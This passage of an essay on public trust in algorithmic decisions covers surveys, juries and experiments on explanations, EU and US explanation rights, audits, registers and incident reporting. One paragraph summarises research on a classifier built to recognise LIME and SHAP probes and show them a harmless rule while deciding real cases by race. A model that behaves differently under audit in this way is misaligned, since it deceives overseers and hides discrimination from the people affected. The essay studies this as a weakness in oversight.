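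*Citizens want the benefits of AI* (Hale, November 2026) reports that people want the benefits of government use of AI but also want to know how decisions are made. Some people would be satisfied with a public list of the systems a government uses, while others want the reasons for the decision in their own case.

Longer discussions with the public help to separate these wishes. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021) describes a British project in which people considered several uses of algorithms. For uses that seemed low-risk, they were content if the information was available to anyone who looked for it. For riskier ones, they also wanted the authority to tell them the basics directly. The research report, BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, records that as the discussions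 went on, some participants became more realistic about how much of this information they would read. They most wanted to know the algorithm's role in the decision, which is much simpler than a list of SHAP values.

A one-question poll probably overstates the demand for detailed explanations, because ticking a box takes little effort and few people will say they would rather not have a right to information. But someone who never requests an explanation may still be glad that she could. She may suspect that a bank will be more careful if it has to explain its decisions on request, just as people who never read a restaurant's hygiene report may like to know that an inspector wrote one.

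Some people think public trust in AI doesn't depend on detailed explanations. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, a spokesperson for the Tony Blair Institute's report *What the UK Thinks about AI* says people want "reassurance that the technology is safe to use and works in their interests". The report itself says that people feel better about well-defined uses with clear benefits, such as assessing cancer risk, and that explanations are one of several safeguards linked to comfort with AI.

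The report aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and reassuring the public serves that aim whether or not a system deserves trust. Atf and Lewis, drawing on earlier writers, distinguish "trust enforcement", which means giving people selected facts to make them trust, from "trust empowerment", which means giving them everything relevant and letting them decide. The second may lead people to trust less.

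### Explanation or accuracy

The polls above don't mention any cost. Researchers have also asked people what they would choose if a more understandable system made more mistakes.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants valued interpretability across a wide range of uses, and valued it more when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But when interpretability meant giving up accuracy, they preferred accuracy, especially in those same high-stakes situations.

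Two citizens' juries in England reached a more mixed verdict. In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the population questions experts for several days and then votes. The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit, organised these juries in Manchester and Coventry with a British partner. The results contributed to guidance on explaining AI decisions, which the government had asked the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute to produce. ICO's *Project explain* (2019) sets out that task.

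*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports the votes of juries of 18 people, each of which sat for five days. In each of four scenarios, the jurors chose between three AI systems, which ranged from easy to explain but less accurate to accurate but unexplained. They favoured accuracy in the two medical scenarios, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. In the other two, recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. They thought an explanation could help a rejected person do better next time and help others spot bias.

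The stakes alone can't explain this, because a criminal case is also serious. A likelier reason is that the jurors thought an explanation would be more useful in some cases than in others. A patient having a stroke needs the right treatment at once and can't do much with the reasons for a decision, whereas a rejected job applicant can use them. A high accuracy score may also mean less in recruitment, where a model can earn one simply by agreeing with past hiring managers, including prejudiced ones.

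Poll results also depend on how the choice is worded. Suppose an opaque model diagnoses 95 of 100 patients correctly and a readable one diagnoses 85 correctly. A pollster could ask whether patients have a right to know the reasons for a diagnosis, or whether ten more patients should get a wrong diagnosis so that all 100 can have reasons. The same person could reasonably say yes to the first question and no to the second. Both results would be correct, and a newspaper could report either as what the public wants.

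Both questions also leave out whether the trade-off is real. Rudin argued that for tables of meaningful features, readable models often lose little or no accuracy. Job applications and criminal records can both be put into such tables. If a bank's readable and opaque loan models were equally accurate, the bank could not sensibly defend the opaque one by saying that people prefer accuracy. It would need to measure the difference in accuracy first and then ask the public about that number.

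The preference for accuracy still seems genuine in medicine. The Health Foundation's *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combined a national poll with public discussions across the United Kingdom. Health Tech World's *Public wants safety and human oversight at heart of AI regulation* (2026) reports that people wanted regulators to put safety and accuracy ahead of speed and innovation. They weren't choosing between accuracy and explanations, so this doesn't settle the question the juries considered.

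### Giving people an explanation

The things people say they want may not affect their trust, so some researchers have randomly assigned explanations to people and measured their trust afterwards. Unlike the loan officers and doctors in other experiments, these participants receive a decision instead of making one.

Dublin researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group got no explanation, one learned how the AI worked, and one learned how it had reached its recommendation in the case. Participants rated their confidence that the process was reliable and their intention to appeal on seven-point scales. Confidence was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the specific one (ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court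 decisions*, press release, November 2026).

These effects are large, far larger than the usual correlation between explanations and trust would suggest. This may be partly because people expect a court to give reasons, so a ruling without any seems insulting. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Feelings of respect weren't assigned at random, so that figure is only suggestive, but another result points the same way. A general account of how the AI works reduced the wish to appeal almost as much as an account that covered the person's own case.

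If people respond mainly to the courtesy of being told something, a false explanation could work as well as a true one. For the same reason, the fall in appeals is not entirely good, because courts find their mistakes through appeals. A court that wanted fewer complaints could get them by explaining bad rulings politely. The ruling was imaginary, so nobody can know whether the appeals people gave up would have succeeded.

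Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, presented Dutch citizens with two cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to outside inspection did, and some of the extra trust extended to the official who had used the algorithm. But the effects differed between the two cases. Outside inspection may still be the better protection against a bad algorithm, even if it increases trust less.

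Giving people more information about a decision doesn't always increase their trust in it. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course who had marked each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the marks for bias. Students saw their final grade alone, the grade with a short explanation of the adjustment, or both of these plus the raw marks and the calculation. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had received the short explanation. Adding the raw marks and the calculation removed this benefit, perhaps because the marks gave disappointed students something to argue with. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups.

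This study was small, but it used real grades, which is rare in this field. It suggests that explanations matter mostly to people who are disappointed. Students who saw everything lost trust, which was reasonable if the raw marks exposed real unfairness.

### From wanting explanations to trusting more

The surveys are good evidence that people want explanations, and the experiments are fair evidence that an explanation can raise trust in a decision that has gone against someone. Nobody has shown that wanting an explanation is connected to trusting a decision more after receiving one. Survey respondents received no explanation, and most of the experiments didn't measure whether participants had wanted one beforehand. In Vienna, people valued and received a detailed explanation, but it barely affected their trust.

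It is even less certain how much raising one person's trust would raise the public's. Suppose the bank's letters raised trust as much as the court explanations did, by 1.4 points out of seven, and that one adult in fifty received such a letter. Average trust among all adults would rise by 1.4 ÷ 50, or about 0.03 points, too little for any opinion poll to detect. The effect could be larger if recipients talked about the explanations or newspapers reported on them. One well-publicised case in which the stated reason turned out to be false could also have a larger effect, but it would lower trust.

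The missing evidence would have to come from long-term studies of real services. A benefits agency could send explanations from a randomly chosen half of its offices, then follow people in every office's area for several years. It would need to ask both claimants and neighbours who had never made a claim whether they trusted the agency. It would also need to count successful appeals, because a fall would suggest that the explanations were discouraging people with good cases from appealing. The study would have to continue after the agency changed its model, since an applicant who follows the advice in last year's explanation and is refused again may end up trusting the agency less than if it had sent no explanation.

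Explaining each decision to the person it affects may still leave the wider public with little information for judging the system. Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, argues that counterfactual explanations and published technical details both leave people dependent on experts and officials. A loan applicant can learn from a letter that she would have been accepted with £15,000 more income, but not how many people like her the bank refuses, why the bank thinks income should count for so much, or who in the bank decided that it should. Pamuk proposes explanations that cover the whole system, address whether its choices are right, and make sense to ordinary people. Someone who never applies for a loan could use that information, whether it came from the bank, a public register or an outside audit.

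## Legal rights to an explanation and checks by outsiders

Most legal rights to an explanation belong to the person a decision affects, so they do little for someone who has never applied for a loan. A refused applicant may learn a lot or very little, depending on where she lives and how much of the decision the bank left to its model.

### Europe's right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation what it does with data about them. If the organisation makes an important decision about them entirely by computer, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

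The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case concerned an Austrian customer, known as CK. A phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When she asked why, the firm told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit. It claimed that anything more was a trade secret.

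The court ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a list of every step in the calculation is enough, and a company can't refuse to explain a model because it is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, a method called counterfactual explanation. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

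The words "actually applied" nearly make faithfulness a legal requirement, but the ruling gives CK no practical way to check for herself whether an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the firm hand over its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year. She could then have tested whether the formula produced the scores. The CJEU didn't include these disclosures in the right to an explanation, though a court may examine such material and release some of it.

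The right also applies only if the decision is fully automated. The bank's refusal qualifies if a computer rejects everyone below the cut-off, but probably not if a loan officer weighs the score and often overrules it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling, a credit agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Neither ruling binds courts in the UK, which has left the EU and has its own version of the regulation.

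### A second right that has no effect yet

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of the gap for decisions that a person helps to make. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

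Article 86 has formally been in force since 2 August 2026, but nobody can use it until the rules that define high-risk systems also apply, because no system counts as high-risk before then. Those rules were due to start on the same day, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. The Commission had explained how this would affect Article 86 when the delay was still a proposal, in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

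Some applicants may have to wait longer. If a system is already in use on the starting date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining a loan model on new data would count as a significant change. If it doesn't, a bank could keep the same design for years and never have to explain a decision to anyone under Article 86.

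### The reasons American lenders must give

American law requires a less informative explanation but covers far more refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a person or a model made the decision. "You did not reach our minimum score" doesn't count as a reason. But the official commentary on the rule suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also doesn't require the lender to describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

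The commentary allows more than one way to pick the reasons from a credit score. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. In the small loan model, the refused applicant earned £30,000, owed £5,000 and had three late payments. Suppose people who only just pass have, on average, £43,000 in income, £9,000 in debt and one late payment, which gives them exactly 20 points.

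| | Points lost against the average applicant | Points lost against people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 10 |
| Income | 5 | 13 |
| Debt | 2 | none (8 points better) |

With the first method, the letter lists late payments, income and debt. With the second, it lists income and then late payments, and leaves out debt because she owes less than the people who passed. Both letters are lawful and accurate, but she cannot tell which comparison group the bank used. SHAP explanations also change with the choice of comparison group.

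For the refused applicant, the three laws compare roughly as follows.

| | When she could use it | What she would learn | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A computer alone refused her, and she asks | Which of her data the bank used and how, perhaps including a change that would have got her the loan | Whether the account is true, or how the bank treats other people |
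| AI Act, Article 86 | From December 2027, if the bank based its decision on the model's output and she asks | What part the model played and the main elements of the decision | Probably how much each fact counted |
| US credit law | Any lender refused her | The main reasons, usually no more than four | How much she would have to change to be accepted |

None of them obliges the bank to tell her that an equally accurate model would have accepted her. They also don't guarantee that advice she takes from the letter will still work after the bank changes its model.

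### When the decision-maker writes the explanation

Under all three laws, the bank explains its own refusal. It has an interest in giving reasons that sound sensible and are hard to dispute, and it can often choose from several true ones. Suppose a model uses income and postcode, and the applicant would have got the loan with either £15,000 more income or an address two streets away. A letter that mentions only income is accurate, but it leaves out the postcode, which might have given her grounds for a discrimination complaint.

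A dishonest company can also design a model so that explanations of it are misleading. LIME and SHAP both run a model on altered records, many of which look artificial. In "Fooling LIME and SHAP", published in 2020, Dylan Slack and co-authors built a classifier that recognised such records. It based its decisions about real people on their race but applied a harmless rule to the altered records, so the explanations mostly described the harmless rule. An auditor who had only the explanations could have approved a model that used race to decide every real applicant's case.

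There is no evidence that Dun & Bradstreet did anything of this kind, and CK's misleading score may have been a mistake. But the Austrian court saw clear signs that the firm's account of her rating was contrary to the facts. CK was lucky that she could point to a contradiction, since a very good score didn't fit the refusal. If the firm had sent her a false account that fit the refusal, she would probably have believed it.

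The ruling's remedy is for a regulator or court to examine the information behind the explanation. This can work, but somebody has to pursue the case, and few people would do that for years over €10 a month. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, and the case still had to go back to Vienna.

### Trusting what has passed a test

People could also judge a model by its results, without an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in a well-known 2019 article, "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions". Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because studies show that the drugs work. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it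 often is in medicine, it is a mistake to choose an explainable system over a more accurate one. He thinks a system should instead be shown to work on a well-defined task, and that doctors should use it only for that task.

Part of the argument is that good explanations have misled doctors. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient is more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The reasoning was easy to follow, but when a large American trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

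One reply is that tests miss rare failures. If a kind of failure never occurs in $n$ independent test cases, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about $3/n$. A bank that tests its model on 1,000 loans and never sees a certain kind of wrongful refusal can rule out only rates above about 0.3%. If it has 100,000 applicants a year, the model could still be wrongly refusing 300 of them in this way. Medicines have the same problem. Vioxx, a painkiller, passed its trials and was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a further trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

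A single test also can't certify a loan model for good, because the model's accuracy depends on a changing economy, whereas a pill contains the same chemical every year. Even moving a model to a new place can make it less accurate. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 27,700 of their hospital's patients. It missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. This result supports London as much as it counts against him, because it is a strong argument for more testing by people who don't sell the model.

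Better testing doesn't answer the objection that people are owed reasons they can contest. Even if the bank's model is right 95% of the time, the applicant doesn't know whether her case is among the other 5%. The CJEU relied on the point that people can't properly use their right to challenge automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. A recital to the AI Act, reproduced by Springlex, likewise states that an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant who knows which facts counted against her can look for mistakes in them, which a test certificate doesn't allow her to do.

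London's argument is therefore strongest in medicine, where it started. Doctor and patient both want the treatment to work, and they usually find out whether it did. A bank, by contrast, loses only a little profit when it refuses a reliable borrower, and it never finds out that she would have repaid.

### Trustworthiness before trust

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, has criticised campaigns to raise public trust since giving the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002. In O'Neill's view, more trust is a foolish aim because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. People should trust only those who are honest, competent and reliable at a particular task. O'Neill argues that institutions can't make people trust them, but they can be trustworthy and give people good evidence of it.

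O'Neill doubts that transparency alone provides such evidence. An organisation can publish everything and still leave people unable to judge it, because they can't find what matters or can't tell whether it is true. People need information they can understand and assess, for example by asking questions or checking it against another source. O'Neill adds that it helps when an institution makes itself vulnerable. A shop that takes back unwanted socks without question gives customers a reason to trust it, because it loses money if it sells bad ones. A bank could similarly pay compensation whenever the reason in a refusal letter turned out to be false.

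By O'Neill's standard, a counterfactual that an outsider can test is more useful than a page of SHAP values, and a model designed to be readable is better still. But hardly anyone can assess a loan model personally, so most people need someone to do it for them.

Afroogh and colleagues proposed in 2026 to replace explanation with verification by qualified experts, who would follow agreed protocols and make no claim about what happens inside the model. They define trust as psychological confidence, which can come from familiarity alone, and reliance as practical dependence on a system that performs consistently. They intend verification to support reliance. Their plan also includes scientific standards for what AI predictions can establish, systems adapted to different groups of users, and continued study of models' internals by specialists.

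They have good reason to be dissatisfied with current explanations. They cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems, which found that users understood a system best when they could interact with it and it adapted to them, and that few systems offered this.

The proposal works best where experts know the right answer. A panel of radiologists can compare a model's diagnoses with biopsy results, but a panel reviewing a bank's refusals would have nothing similar to check them against. A certificate also wouldn't satisfy the GDPR, since CK asked why the firm had rated her badly, and a certificate would only show that it usually rates people well. The public would also have to trust the certifiers. That may be easier than trusting the bank, but only if the certifiers are independent and publish enough for others to check their work.

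### Independent audits

In an audit, an outsider examines a system and reports on it. New York City has the best-studied law requiring one. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants have needed an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. If 40% of men and 30% of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers must post a summary on their websites. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit doesn't test whether the tool picks good workers.

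Few employers seem to comply. For the 2024 study "Null Compliance", Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 people search the websites of 391 employers. The searchers found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use such tools and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers theirs. Applicants can't tell why an employer has posted no report. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

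The EU doesn't require an outside audit of a loan model either. The AI Act provides for independent assessors and includes credit scoring in a list of uses, but according to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the assessors will examine only the biometric systems on that list. Lenders and their suppliers will assess their own systems. National authorities can investigate afterwards, but many countries have been slow to set this up. About a year after member states were due to designate their authorities, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point, three of them provisionally.

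Some evidence suggests that audits can affect trust. In a 2023 study by Nicolas Scharowski and co-authors, 302 people rated imaginary uses of AI and said they would trust the AI more, and be more willing to use it, if it carried a label showing that an independent auditor had certified it. But nobody had audited anything, so the study shows that people respond to a label, and a careless auditor's label might work just as well. The effect may also be modest, since outside inspection raised trust less than an explanation did in Grimmelikhuijsen's Dutch experiments.

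### Public registers

A register lists the systems an organisation uses. British public bodies fill in a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts with them directly. The record has a short summary for the public and a longer section on who is responsible for the tool, what data it uses, how staff are involved in decisions, and what risks the organisation has identified. The government publishes these records on its website. They describe systems rather than individual decisions, so they could be useful to someone who has never dealt with the agency. The scheme doesn't cover private companies such as the bank.

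The government made the records compulsory for its departments in February 2024. By January 2025 it had published only 33, which concerned Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The number has grown since, but when a record is missing, readers still can't tell whether the department doesn't use a tool or hasn't filled in the form. Each body also writes its own record, so it has the same conflict of interest as when it writes a refusal letter.

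The EU is setting up a public database where suppliers will register high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed that companies shouldn't have to register a system used in a high-risk area if they had decided themselves that it wasn't high-risk. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, describes this proposal as one of the worst parts of the reform, because companies could have exempted themselves without public notice. The final law still requires these companies to register but lets them provide less information, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). This at least lets journalists and campaigners see which companies have decided that their systems aren't high-risk and ask why.

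People say in surveys that they want this kind of openness, but nobody seems to have measured whether a register changes their trust. Any direct effect is probably small, since few people will ever look at a register. Registers may have more effect through what those few people find, which could rightly lower trust in a badly run system.

### Incident reports

Incident reports record what went wrong with a system, whereas audits and registers mostly describe how it is supposed to work. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The public won't automatically see these reports. Like Article 86, the duty has no practical effect on loan models until December 2027.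 The Commission still hadn't published its final guidance on what to report when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in 2026.

The public can already read the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures that has been online since 2020. Its editors rely heavily on news stories, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's embarrassing remark than many refusals that attract no press coverage. It can't show how often systems fail, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how much people use each system.

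Experience with medicines suggests that most of a model's mistakes will go unreported. Doctors in many countries have been able to report suspected side effects for decades, yet when Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006, the typical study found that 94% of side effects were never reported to the authorities. The reports are still valuable, since a few dozen can reveal a danger that the trials missed. But side effects are easier to notice than most of a loan model's mistakes. A patient knows that she feels ill, but when a bank refuses a reliable borrower, neither the borrower nor the bank has an obvious sign that the model was wrong.

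There is no good evidence yet on how incident reporting affects trust in AI. More reports might well reduce trust at first, even if the systems hadn't become worse. But someone deciding whether to trust the bank would find a list of its past mistakes and what it did about them easier to assess than an explanation of its model.
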